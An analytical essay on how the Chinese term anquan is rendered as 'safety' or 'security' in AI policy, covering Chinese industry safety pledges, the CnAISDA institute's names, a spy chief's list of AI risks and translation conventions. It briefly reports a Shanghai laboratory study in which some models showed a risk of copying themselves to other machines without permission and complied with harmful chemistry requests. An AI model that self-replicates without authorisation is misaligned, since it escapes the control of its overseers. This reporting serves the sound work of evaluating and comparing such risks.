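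CAICT's next step is better evidence for Singer's view than the shared wording is. According to Concordia AI, CAICT asked the companies to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, two of the best-known Western documents on catastrophic risk. The organisers were evidently thinking at least partly about catastrophic risk.

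Elmgren and colleagues report that by October 2025 none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. They also report that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round of the Chinese pledge. A reader's comment under their article disputes this, saying that the July 2025 text was a plan for future work that no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first pledge. CAICT's announcement is consistent with the first point, since it names research institutions as the presenters and lists no company signatures.

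A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review cites a more recent Concordia AI finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results with any release over the previous year.

### Clark's headline

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summed up the case for convergence in the headline of *Import AI 422*, which includes the words "China cares about the same safety risks as us" (Clark, 2025). He was writing about a study by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institution, not about the companies' pledge.

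The laboratory tested about twenty Chinese and Western models for dangerous abilities, including helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, and copying themselves to other machines without permission. No model could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, but most complied with plainly harmful requests about chemistry. Alibaba's Qwen models showed the greatest risk of uncontrolled copying. Clark thought two of the experiments were poorly constructed, but he found "almost a 1:1 overlap" between the risks in the study and those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report on for their own models. Elmgren and colleagues add that the laboratory used the British institute's testing software.

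This is strong evidence that some Chinese researchers study the same dangers as Western ones, and it doesn't depend on how anyone translates anquan, because the tests themselves are similar. It is much weaker evidence about China as a whole. Clark himself pointed out that many Chinese companies also test whether their models follow Party doctrine, and that the study didn't include such tests.

### Colville's objection

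Alex Colville of the China Media Project replied to both men in 2025. He called the pledge a perfect example of "imagined convergence" and argued that Chinese companies understand its promises through the national standard for generative AI. The standard's list of main risks starts with violations of socialist core values. Ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to the standard and its companions. Drafts had existed since February 2024, so all seventeen knew what regulators wanted when they signed. He concludes that the standards are "probably a fair reflection" of what "AI safety and security" means in the pledge, with political security first.

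The link between the standard and the pledge is weaker than it appears, because a company that helps write a rule may use its key term in a different sense elsewhere. TC260 used anquan in the title of the standard, which is mostly about content, and in the title of its governance framework, which also covers loss of control and weapons. The other seven signatories did not take part in drafting the standard, as far as Colville reports. The pledge's omission of political control doesn't settle what anquan means there either, because the companies already had to control political content and didn't need to promise to do so.

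The pledge does contain one political phrase, a promise to use "high-level safety and security measures to support high-quality development" (以高水平安全保障高质量发展), which echoes Xi's frequent message that China must balance development and security. But Chinese organisations use such phrases in documents on all sorts of subjects, so this one doesn't show that red-teaming under the pledge means testing for ideology.

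Colville's argument about priorities is stronger. A company can't legally launch a chatbot in China until it has registered with the CAC and met the content rules, but it can ignore the pledge without legal penalty. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, explained that the country's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reporting to the government. A company with a limited budget would presumably pay for the compulsory tests first.

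In 2019 and 2020 the same industry alliance prepared an earlier pledge on self-discipline, and its recommendations became a foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Singer takes this as a sign that the new pledge could also grow into regulation. But this precedent also supports Colville's argument, because regulators used those earlier rules largely to control politically sensitive content and might use the new pledge in the same way.

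Colville also tested three Chinese chatbots from companies that had signed the pledge: Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek's R1-0528. He asked each in English to recommend "any Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programs". He took the subject from a set of sample test questions in which efforts to preserve Uyghur culture count as "undermining national unity". A body involved in drafting the standard had helped write the questions.

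Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models wrote about the government's work to preserve the culture of all ethnic groups but named no programmes. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes and government initiatives, and added a reminder about national unity. Colville also reports that when asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's model answered that there was "no such thing".

Two questions put to three models can't establish much, especially as Colville reports only one model's answer about Taiwan. Chatbots often answer the same question differently on different days, and he doesn't mention repeating the questions or putting them to Western models for comparison. The answers do fit his claim that these companies train their models to follow the Party's line, which Clark had already assumed. They don't show whether the companies also test for biological weapons or loss of control.

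Singer and Colville disagree partly about what counts as convergence. Singer mainly compares two sets of promises, while Colville describes the conditions under which companies may operate, and both descriptions can be true. Colville also makes an argument that doesn't depend on what the pledge means. He cites the AI safety writer Benjamin Hilton, who counts AI that helps authoritarian governments control information among the catastrophic risks. On that view, a Chinese company that carries out its content rules well makes one of those risks worse, even if it keeps every promise in the pledge.

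The word anquan itself does not seem to have misled Singer or Clark. Singer printed the Chinese title and set out the differences, and Clark mentioned the doctrine tests.

### An institute with two names

The body that launched in Paris on 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit, is called 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 in Chinese. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) translates this as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Its official English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. The official English name puts safety before development, replaces "network" (网络) with "association" and leaves out "research" (研究).

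*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) suggests that the founders put "safety" first in English for foreigners and "development" first in Chinese for readers at home. Official texts usually put development first, as the Global AI Governance Initiative does, so the English order is the unusual one, which supports this interpretation. The website also supports it, because it existed only in English and its address contained "aisi", the usual abbreviation for "AI safety institute".

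Singer and colleagues also give a practical explanation for the word "association". People might have confused a similarly named Chinese "network" with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, had formed without China.

An earlier website, archived in September 2024, had the same Chinese name but a different English one, "China AI Development and Safety Network". DigiChina found no people or organisations named on it, so it may have had no connection with CnAISDA. But CnAISDA's own supporters also varied the English name:

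- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and the body's most prominent advocate, put development first and used "Network" in Paris. According to Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit*, she explained that the name was meant to stress collaboration.
- Her newspaper article, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), put safety first but kept "Network".
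- A report on the launch by one of its organisers, the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, has "Development and Safety Association" in the headline and "Safety and Development Association" in the last paragraph. It also calls the companies' pledge a "Security Commitment".

The English version of the body's founding document also shifts the emphasis toward safety. Singer and colleagues print both versions. In the Chinese, countries want to cooperate on "AI development and safety governance" (人工智能发展和安全治理), while the English omits development and reads "AI safety and governance".

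A larger difference concerns catastrophic risk. The English version proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could threaten humanity. The Chinese version proposes only to "give early warning" (进行预警) of such systems and doesn't mention thresholds. Both versions call for scientific consensus on red lines, so the concern about catastrophe appears in both. But a threshold is a specific commitment of the kind companies made in Seoul, and Elmgren and colleagues quote the English phrase when they describe what the document advocates. English readers could reasonably expect a more definite commitment than the Chinese version contains.

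### What the institute does, and what observers expected

CnAISDA is mainly a way for Chinese experts to talk to foreign ones. Its eight members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory whose study impressed Clark. In October 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, according to Elmgren and colleagues, whereas the British institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's leaders say they have government support, and an official at the state planning agency has confirmed this, but it isn't clear which part of the government is responsible for it.

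The member institutions do the testing. Singer and colleagues found that the tests range from checking for output that might harm China's image to checking whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals, so the members' work includes both political control and the risks that Western institutes study.

CnAISDA has since become more active on testing. In July 2026 it held a closed workshop in Shanghai on evaluations and standards for frontier AI, with more than 70 participants from China and abroad. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, named misuse, loss of control over long-running AI and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks. But the tests he presented were his Tsinghua team's work. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) still describes CnAISDA as a "collaborative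 network" and a platform for dialogue.

Some observers had expected China to set up a state institute that would test models. Elmgren and colleagues trace this expectation to the Third Plenum's clause on an AI anquan supervision system, which many people took as a hint of such an institute. The plenum was in July 2024, seven months before the English name became public, so the name can't have created the expectation. The translation of the clause may have contributed, since an "AI safety supervision system" sounds more like the British institute of the time than an "AI security supervision system" does. But the word "supervision" and the British and American examples would have led people to expect a testing body anyway.

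Specialists who examined the new body weren't misled by its name either. Five days before the launch, DigiChina explained the literal meaning of the Chinese, described the body as a consortium of existing institutions, and found no clear sign that it was a government office. Concordia AI questioned its testing capabilities soon afterwards. In *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest (2024) had already looked for Chinese institutions that did similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, and those they described included most of CnAISDA's members.

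The English wording most likely to mislead was the label "Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", which appeared on the Paris summit's list of side events. The word "Association" suggests a group of members more than a government laboratory. The articles by DigiChina and by Singer and colleagues both have "AI safety institute" in their titles, and someone who read only the titles could easily imagine officials testing models in Beijing.

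## The Ministry of State Security on AI

The Ministry of State Security is China's civilian intelligence service, responsible for foreign intelligence, counterintelligence and political security. Greitens (2025) finds that the ministry has become more visible, and apparently more influential, under Xi. Its minister, Chen Yixin, has written about AI at growing length. The dangers he describes usually come from somebody hostile, so "security" is often the better translation of anquan. Even with that translation, English readers may not realise whose security Chen puts first.

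### "Safe/secure, reliable and controllable"

Chinese leaders have asked for years that AI be 安全、可靠、可控. Translators often write "safe, reliable and controllable", while Sheehan writes "safe/secure, reliable and controllable".

With "safe" alone, a reader might take the phrase as an engineer's specification for a machine that hurts nobody, works every time and stops when its operator tells it to. Sheehan thinks that in leaders' speeches the phrase long referred to national security and sovereign control over the technology, not to the systems' technical safety. If a Chinese hospital used a diagnostic model that ran on an American company's servers, the model might be safe and reliable by any engineer's standard, but China wouldn't control it, because the company or the American government could cut off access. The word "secure" at least suggests this concern about control.

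The context supports Sheehan. Just before he uses the phrase, Xi tells officials to guard against AI's potential risks and protect "people's interests and national security", in a sentence that the People's Daily quoted again in June 2026. Official translators don't always convey this second meaning. Xinhua's English report on the April 2025 study session, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), uses only "safe", as do the two think tanks' translations.

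Newer Chinese texts give more support to translating anquan as "safe". In July 2026 a Xinhua commentary explained the phrase through Xi's remark that AI should be a "trustworthy tool" (可信工具), and warned of technology that slips out of control and harms human welfare. Zhang Hongshi, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, used the shorter form 安全可控 in a People's Daily essay in December 2026. The risks he lists include hallucinations, deepfakes and systems that escape control, and he wants a human backstop for high-risk systems. But the older meaning also remains in Zhang's essay, which supports international cooperation on condition that China protects its national security and development interests.

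One English reading of Chen depends heavily on this phrase. In April 2025 he published a long essay on national security in Qiushi, the Party's theoretical journal, with one paragraph on technology. Concordia AI translated the phrase in that paragraph with a slash, then a few lines later wrote "safe, reliable, and controllable" and took it as a sign that Chen was concerned about loss of control. If Sheehan is right about the older usage, the phrase is a slogan and weak evidence of that concern. By Concordia AI's own summary, the rest of the paragraph was about AI's explosive growth, advanced countries that block latecomers, and technology that could reshape civilisation and global power. The last of these could include loss of control, but Chen apparently didn't mention it. Concordia AI knew that anquan was ambiguous, so if it read too much into the phrase, the more likely cause is "controllable",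 which doesn't specify who controls what.

### Chen's six risks

On 13 September 2026 Chen published an article entirely about AI in China Cyberspace (中国网信), the journal of the CAC. Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, gives the title as 全面筑牢人工智能安全屏障 推动人工智能健康有序发展. David Cowhig translates the first half as "Comprehensively Build a Strong Security Barrier for Artificial Intelligence". Chen invokes the national security doctrine in the opening paragraph and later lists six risks. The table is based on the Chinese text that the finance site JRJ reposted.

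| Order | Risk | Chen's examples | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political security | "Hostile forces" use deepfakes, AI-generated posts and bot accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict | Misuse, political control |
| 2 | Hacking | AI finds software flaws and helps write malware, which endangers critical infrastructure | Misuse |
| 3 | Espionage and leaks | Foreign spies mine data; Chinese users put sensitive material into foreign AI products; outsiders take over AI agents | Misuse, attacks |
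| 4 | Technological monopoly | Some countries restrict exports, dominate standards and keep their models closed | None of the four |
| 5 | Social governance | Opaque algorithms and poisoned data worsen bias; people abuse personal information; nobody knows who is liable for automated decisions | Accidents, attacks, misuse |
| 6 | Warfare | Armies use AI for intelligence and targeting, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | Misuse, if acts of war count |

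The first risk belongs under two concerns because Chen describes people misusing AI, and he wants to protect political security, together with the security of the system and its ideology. To show how far the political danger could spread, he notes that AI had more than 500 million users in China by June 2026.

English speakers would readily call the second risk a security risk. It counts as misuse here because the AI does what its user wants and the victim is someone else. Chen names two American models as landmarks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and glosses them in Chinese as "myth" (神话) and "cyber" (赛博). He describes a new phase in which hackers find flaws on an industrial scale and AI fights AI.

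Accidents appear only in the fifth risk, and loss of human control isn't on the list. The omission is striking because the CAC released a new version of its AI governance framework the next day with "loss of control" as a core risk (see Martin, below). Chen had very probably heard of the problem, since Xi had spoken about it in July. The more likely reason for the omission is that an intelligence service mostly looks for enemies, and a system that escapes everyone's control isn't an enemy in the usual sense.

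### Whether the order is a ranking

Chen doesn't say that he ranked the six risks, but Party doctrine puts political security above the other domains. In his half of *Chinese Assessments of AI*, written with Arcesati, Creemers had also found that managing risk came first in Chinese writing on AI, particularly where "regime integrity" was at stake.

The ministry has used other orders, however. Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) summarises an article the ministry published that November, which began with data theft, then covered cyberattacks, the economy and the military. Neither this summary nor Cai's report on the article for the South China Morning Post mentions political security. Political security therefore didn't automatically come first, and the ministry probably chose to put it there in 2026.

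Still, the risk listed first is not necessarily the one given the most weight. In September 2025 Chen wrote about cybersecurity in the same CAC journal, and China Daily listed political infiltration first among his risks, ahead of cyberattacks. But *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports that he called foreign suppression of China's cyber industry the greatest external risk.

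The April 2025 essay gave AI one paragraph, in which foreign attempts to hold China back were a main theme. Seventeen months later, Chen devoted a whole article to AI, and that complaint came fourth. The article was also much more concrete, citing named products and a recent war. Part of this change had already appeared in another Qiushi essay in April 2026. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists six categories of threat in that essay, starting with foreign-backed subversion and ending with the great powers' contest over technology, and connects Chen's remarks on AI to the Iran conflict. The essay's English version, *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (Chen, 2026), credits Claude as translator, and Chen's article five months later named another Claude model as a sign of danger.

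### Three accounts in English

China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) opens with Chen's proposal for a system to prevent and control AI risks. The Chinese term (人工智能安全风险防治体系) includes anquan, but the newspaper left it out and so avoided choosing between "safety" and "security". Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, includes it, writing "AI security risks". He also uses "security" for the baseline requirement of AI policy, but "safe" for the direction in which AI should develop.

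The third account is a story by the news agency AFP that the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet Daily News carried as *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*. It is a feature on Chinese attitudes to AI and uses Chen's article as one piece of evidence, so there is no reason to expect it to cover all six risks.

| | China Daily | AFP | Cowhig's introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts first | A system to control AI risks | The hacking ability of top models | Ideological security |
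| Political security | First of the risks | Not mentioned | Discussed in most detail |
| Hacking | Second of the risks | The main danger | Not mentioned |
| Other omissions | The names of the American models, the Iran conflict | The rest of Chen's list | Foreign technology controls, social governance |

China Daily presents the risks in the same order as Chen and quotes his warning of a "direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security". Its reference to "some countries and organizations" is close to Chen's wording in that sentence. But it leaves out the two American products he had just named, so someone who read only China Daily would have less idea of whom he had in mind.

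AFP's readers would probably misidentify Chen's first priority. The story reports that the hacking ability of AI models is leading Beijing to see the dangers "in a new light", and then that Chen, the spy chief, has warned of a threat to national security. An English reader will naturally connect the two and think of hackers. In Chinese doctrine, though, national security includes the protection of Party rule, which is where Chen begins. AFP also gives deepfakes as an example of what Chinese policymakers worried about "until now", although they are among the first things Chen mentions in his first risk. "National security" is an accurate translation, but it does not convey the term's political meaning. No reader seems to have reported being misled by it.

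Cowhig's introduction to the translation explains what political security means, which neither news story does. He writes that cheap, convincing, machine-written discourse could threaten the Party's leadership and the socialist system. He also mentions espionage and weapons, but he leaves out Chen's discussion of hacking and says more about China's plans to spread AI through the economy than about the dangers.

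Other headlines split the same way. *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (Business Standard, 2026) and *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) appeared on the same day and covered the same article. Stan's text goes beyond its headline and lists all six risks in order. Someone who only skimmed the headlines could have thought Chen was warning about unrest or about American hacking tools, depending on the outlet.

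### Hacking as a shared concern

Some observers think that AI-enabled hacking has brought Chinese and American concerns closer. Kevin Xu, founder of the American hedge fund Interconnected Capital, told AFP that there were "more similarities than differences" on AI safety, although people in China don't argue about the subject in public as Americans do. He expected the effect of unsupervised AI agents on cybersecurity to be among the Chinese government's biggest worries. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought both countries were developing a more realistic and shared understanding of the risks.

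Chen's second risk supports them. He describes tools that find flaws in bulk, automatically link them into an attack and let less skilled people do complex hacking. Western officials describe the danger in much the same way. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) compares Chen's article with a June warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance expected the most advanced models to reshape cyber operations within months.

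The two governments' responses are also similar. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes an American executive order of 2 June 2026 that set up federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release, and attributes the change of policy to Mythos. Chen wants stronger security reviews and a platform that monitors AI risks and gives early warning. As part of his third risk, he warns that outsiders can remotely take over devices through "Lobster" (龙虾) and other open-source agents, a concern that a Western security engineer would share.

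But two governments can fear the same ability because each expects the other to use it. Chen's examples are American, and Martin points out that Chen accuses neither model of involvement in an attack and doesn't discuss China's own hacking. Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese-speaking group was using Claude to look for unknown software flaws. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026), written at a Chinese institute of international relations, responded to the new model by warning of sharper geopolitical competition. Rivals can still cooperate, and sometimes agree to limit a weapon they both fear, but fearing each other's use of it isn't the same as facing a common danger.

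Chen's fourth risk makes agreement harder because he lists export controls among the dangers of AI, while American officials defend them as a security measure. Sun, who was hopeful about shared understanding, also told AFP that China worries about "security" becoming a tool to restrict its technology. Chen's first risk matches Western concerns only partly at best. Western governments also fear foreign deepfakes and propaganda, but his "political rumours" and "harmful information" are broad enough to include speech those governments would protect, such as criticism of the Party.

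The worry about hacking also predates Mythos. In *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*, Liu reported on a 2023 article in which Chen warned of cyberattacks that could disrupt transport, energy, finance and communications, and called online rumours the most prevalent hazard. The new models gave Chen better evidence for his fear of cyberattacks, but he had voiced it long before AFP described Beijing as seeing the dangers in a new light.

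## How translators handle the word, and a proposal to change the Chinese

Translators of Chinese AI policy handle anquan in four main ways. They keep the official English title, use one English word throughout and explain it in a note, choose between "safety" and "security" case by case, or print both words with a slash. Each approach is defensible but loses something.

### Four conventions

The official English title is the safest choice for a citation because other people can search for it. TC260's standard for generative AI services has Chinese and English titles on its cover, so a lawyer can copy the English one without interpreting anquan. Copying the title doesn't help with the clauses, though, because the text after the cover is in Chinese. It also repeats the issuing body's inconsistencies, such as TC260's use of "security" for this standard and "safety" for its governance framework.

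A default word makes a translation consistent. If translators always wrote "safety" for anquan, and never for anything else, English readers could search for "safety" and find every place where the Chinese has anquan. CSET used "safety" only "in most cases" when it translated TC260's standard, so its readers can't rely on such a search. Any default word will also fit poorly somewhere in a long document, and people who see only an excerpt will miss the translator's note that explains it.

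Choosing case by case produces the most natural English. CSET did this when it translated Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), an unofficial draft law with 96 articles. Seven Chinese experts, including the law professor Zhang Linghan and an engineer from CAICT, circulated the draft in March 2024. In a note to Article 4, the translators explain that 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security" and that they chose "on a case-by-case basis". Most of their choices are easy to accept. For example, carmakers must ensure the "safety" of self-driving vehicles, and the state supports "data security" technology.

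Lawyers generally take a change of wording in a law as a change of meaning. In CSET's translation, companies must carry out a "security risk assessment" before they offer an AI product (Article 42), while developers of very general AI must conduct "safety assessments" (Article 77). The first item that companies must assess under Article 42 is bias and discrimination, though an English reader would probably expect a "security" assessment to be about hackers.

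The translators could consult Article 94 for the drafters' definition of 通用人工智能, the ambiguous Chinese term for "AGI". That article defines five terms, but anquan isn't one of them.

The wording also differs between two versions of the same translation. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, is a version of CSET's English translation. In Article 4, the state assures the "safety and security" of AI, where CSET's PDF has only "safety". Article 42 requires a "safety risk assessment", but Article 54 requires a yearly "security risk assessment" for "critical AI". The PDF has "security risk assessment" in both places, so the Chinese term is almost certainly the same, but a company reading AGORA's version could conclude that ordinary AI needs one kind of test and critical AI another. AGORA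 collected its text five months after the date on the PDF, which suggests that CSET revised the translation, although CSET's web page for it doesn't mention a revision.

The slash form avoids false distinctions of this kind. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a slide report by Concordia AI, uses "AI safety/security" for 人工智能安全 "in cases of ambiguity". It defines AI safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences, including accidents and misuse, and AI security as the prevention of attacks on AI systems. These definitions are close to those of many English-speaking specialists. The report leaves out the protection of model weights, data and buildings because it considers them security matters, but includes the use of AI for cyberattacks or weapons because that belongs to both fields. Sheehan follows the same rule and uses a single word where the context makes the meaning clear.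 Ding also uses the slash, but less regularly.

A slash shows readers that there is one Chinese word and that the translator couldn't, or didn't want to, choose between its meanings. "Safety and security" is easier to read but commits the translator to the stronger claim that the text covers both. Neither form suggests political control. Translators can use the slash only where they notice the ambiguity, so a plain "safety" in Sheehan's article still reflects his judgement about the Chinese.

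### One article, four ways

Article 8 of the draft law lists general duties for everyone who develops, provides or uses AI. They must obey the law, respect social morality, be honest, protect AI anquan, and not endanger national security. The article also encourages developers to build in restrictions that stop users from using AI for illegal activities. It doesn't mention attacks on AI systems. The last column of the table is a judgement of how a company's lawyer might understand the duty.

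| Convention | The duty in Article 8 | Likely understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Official English | None exists for this draft. TC260's title from February 2024 would suggest "protect AI security", and the Third Plenum resolution "protect AI safety" | Depends on which official text the translator borrows from |
| Default word with a note | "protect AI safety", with a note on anquan | Prevent harm from our products |
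| Case by case (CSET's choice) | "protect AI security" | Keep attackers out |
| Slash form | "protect AI safety/security" | Do both, or ask a Chinese colleague |

CSET's choice of "security" in Article 8 seems the least helpful here, because the same translation has "safety and reliability" in Article 7 and "safety risks" in Article 9, so "security" looks like a separate duty. Readers of a law compare its clauses, so the slash form or a strict default word is better than case-by-case choices, even if the English is clumsier. A journalist who quotes a single clause about self-driving cars can write "safety".

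Zhao chose a fifth solution for the English title of his article, *Not All anquan Is the Same*, and left the word untranslated. That works for an article about the word, but few readers would accept it in a translated law.

### How the word affects a comparison of three governments

The choice of English word also matters in research, especially when a computer reads the texts. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025, and concludes that governments that all talk about "AI safety" are not regulating the same thing. A table of Chinese terms in the paper's appendix translates anquan only as "safety", but two tables in the main text give both "safety" and "security".

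Their program moves a window of 15 words along each text and records which terms appear in it together. Common words often share a window by chance, so the program corrects for how common each word is. It uses a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows containing the term x, and P(x, y) is the share containing both terms. A score of 0 means that the two terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and a score of 1 means that they never appear apart. The program links two terms if their score is high enough. For a few key terms, such as "safety", it also keeps frequent pairs even if their scores are lower. This produces a network for each government, and a term's "degree centrality" is the share of other terms it is linked to.

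In the EU network, the term most closely associated with "safety" is "health", with a score of 0.517. In the American network it is "robustness" (0.383), and in the Chinese network the term closest to anquan is "stability" (稳定, 0.242). Guo and Zhang infer that Europeans regulate AI as a product that must not injure people, Americans regulate it as a machine that must work reliably, and the Chinese government regulates it as part of the social order. They call anquan "operationally synonymous with the maintenance of social order".

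The translation "safety" in the appendix can't have changed any of these figures, because the program counted the Chinese word and the English is only a label. It could still mislead someone who used the appendix alone. The table lists anquan 196 times, and the matching tables list "safety" 154 times in the EU texts and 26 times in the American ones. It would be easy to conclude that Chinese officials write about safety more than Europeans do. But the EU texts also contain "security" 93 times, which brings the total for both words to 247. (The three collections differ in size, so raw counts are a poor comparison in any case.)

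The ambiguity of the word anquan is a more serious problem for the findings. Guo and Zhang describe anquan as a "super-node" that joins technical safety to national security, and take this as evidence that Chinese governance dissolves the distinction. But any Chinese text would produce a single node, even if its author were an engineer who kept the two ideas separate. Anquan has a degree centrality of 0.286, the highest in the Chinese network, but "safety" has the same score in the other two networks, where "security" is a separate node with a score of 0.245. If Guo and Zhang had merged the two English words into one node, that node might well have had more links than anquan.

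Guo and Zhang also combined some fixed phrases into single terms, using a custom dictionary of more than 200 entries that they don't print. A reader therefore can't tell whether "national anquan" or "network anquan" counted toward the total for anquan. Including them would make the word seem more associated with politics or hacking.

Some of the associations rest on very few mentions. "Stability" appears in 135 windows of the Chinese texts, which is only about nine mentions, since each mention falls into 15 successive windows. "Robustness" appears in 15 windows of the American texts, apparently from one mention. Only 128 of the 2,294 Chinese windows that contain anquan also contain "stability", so "synonymous" is much too strong a word for the association between them.

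Guo and Zhang's best evidence about China doesn't depend on anquan. They also measured which terms have links to other well-connected terms, and the highest-scoring terms in the Chinese texts refer to generated content and the labels that companies must attach to it. This fits China's binding AI rules, which mostly concern content. To find out what anquan refers to, someone would have to read all 196 uses and sort them by concern before running the program.

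### Zhao's proposal

In May 2026 Zhao proposed changing the Chinese instead. Computer scientists and engineers would keep 安全 (anquan) for safety and write security as 安保 (anbao), or 安保性 for security as a property. AI security would become 人工智能安保, and cybersecurity would become 网络安保. "Security-informed safety" would become 安保知情安全, which uses anquan only once.

Zhao worries most about records. Colleagues can sort out an ambiguous word in conversation, but they can't do this for a review checklist or database field that uses the same word for both ideas. He also points out that Chinese has established terms for information security and cybersecurity but no distinct word for security in general, so it is unclear what to call the field that also includes physical protection, supply chains and model theft.

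He prefers anbao because Chinese speakers already use it for the protection of people and places. For example, China's embassy in Peru, the Peruvian police and an association of Chinese companies there have a joint anbao mechanism. The word also combines easily with others. Zhao rejects three alternatives:

- 安防 (anfang) makes people think of cameras, door locks and burglar alarms, so it is too narrow for cryptography or access control.
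- 保密性 (baomixing) means only confidentiality and leaves out integrity and availability.
- 安全防护 ("anquan protection") explains the idea but is too long to build other terms from.

He also mentions 保护性, 防护性 and 保障性, which all suggest protection or assurance, but gives no specific objection to them.

Authors would still cite laws and standards by their official titles, and could add a note at first use, such as "信息安全 (information security; in this article, 信息安保)". In their own analysis, they would no longer use anquan alone to mean security, especially in titles and keywords. In his writing rules, Zhao also suggests that authors who adopt the distinction cite his article, so that they don't have to argue for it again.

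He answers three objections. The first, which he calls the strongest, is that anquan is already fixed in laws, textbooks and professional qualifications. He replies that authors can start with new papers, courses and glossaries, and that the proposed word will die out if nobody finds it useful. He adds that the change becomes more urgent as the ambiguous word spreads to more forms and databases, which may be true but doesn't make the change easier.

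The second objection is that anbao doesn't sound like a computing term. Zhao replies that "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud" also came from outside computing, and that a word associated with public protection suits attacks on cars and power plants. The third objection is that safety and security are too intertwined to separate. He answers that doctors distinguish causes from symptoms although the two are connected, and that engineers can study how a break-in leads to a crash only if they have a name for each. This is his most convincing reply, because the safety case for a self-driving car needs both safety and security analysis.

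"Misuse" would remain difficult to translate. Zhao's English text uses the word under both safety and security, but his Chinese text uses 误用 (using something wrongly) under safety and 滥用 (abusing it) under security. A translator who writes "misuse" for both loses the difference between a driver who misunderstands the autopilot and a criminal who exploits a chatbot.

### A nuclear precedent

Nuclear specialists already make the distinction Zhao wants, although he doesn't mention them. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Chinese publications use 核安全 for nuclear safety and 核安保 for nuclear security. China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center also has 核安保 in its Chinese name. This shows that engineers and officials can adopt anbao (安保) when an international body and its documents require the distinction.

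But the distinction hasn't spread far beyond specialists. Chinese diplomats called the Nuclear Security Summits 核安全峰会, using anquan, and the 2025 white paper on national security uses 核安全 where its official English version has "nuclear safety and security". If the same happens with AI, researchers will write about 人工智能安保 while Party leaders continue to write 人工智能安全.

The proposal would help foreign readers of policy modestly at best, because under Zhao's rule the documents that cause them the most trouble would keep their names. It would also add confusion during the transition, since anquan would mean only safety in papers that had adopted the proposal and either safety or security everywhere else.

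### Political control under a two-way split

Dividing anquan in two would do little to make political control visible. Suppose a chatbot writes that people should overthrow the socialist system. Under Zhao's test of direction, this is a safety problem because the chatbot is affecting the world around it, so the word stays anquan. If a hostile user tricked the chatbot into writing it, an engineer might call the problem anbao. Translators would also have a new reason to write "safety" for content rules, which hides the political rules among them.

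A separate term for content would help more. Chinese has one, "content anquan" (内容安全), but the usual translations are unclear. Article 47 of the draft law requires companies to prevent "false and harmful information" and other prohibited content. Its heading is "Content Security" in CSET's PDF and "Content Safety and Security" in AGORA, and a reader could take either to mean protecting files from theft. "Content control" would be clearer. "Political control" would be too narrow, because the rules also cover fraud and pornography.

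### Five checks for a reader

Whatever happens to Zhao's proposal, people who read Chinese AI policy in English need a way to work out what a particular anquan refers to. Five checks will usually settle it:

1. Find out who issued the document and what that body mostly regulates.
2. Read the sentences around the clause, and see which noun stands next to anquan.
3. Look for a list of risks or incidents, and sort the entries into attacks, accidents, misuse and political control.
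4. See what companies have to test, and what makes them fail.
5. Compare the official English, if there is any, with other translations.

The risks and the tests should count most, because companies have to act on them. The issuer and the official English of TC260's generative AI standard both suggest that it is about cybersecurity. Only the list of 31 risks and the pass rates show that it is mainly about content.

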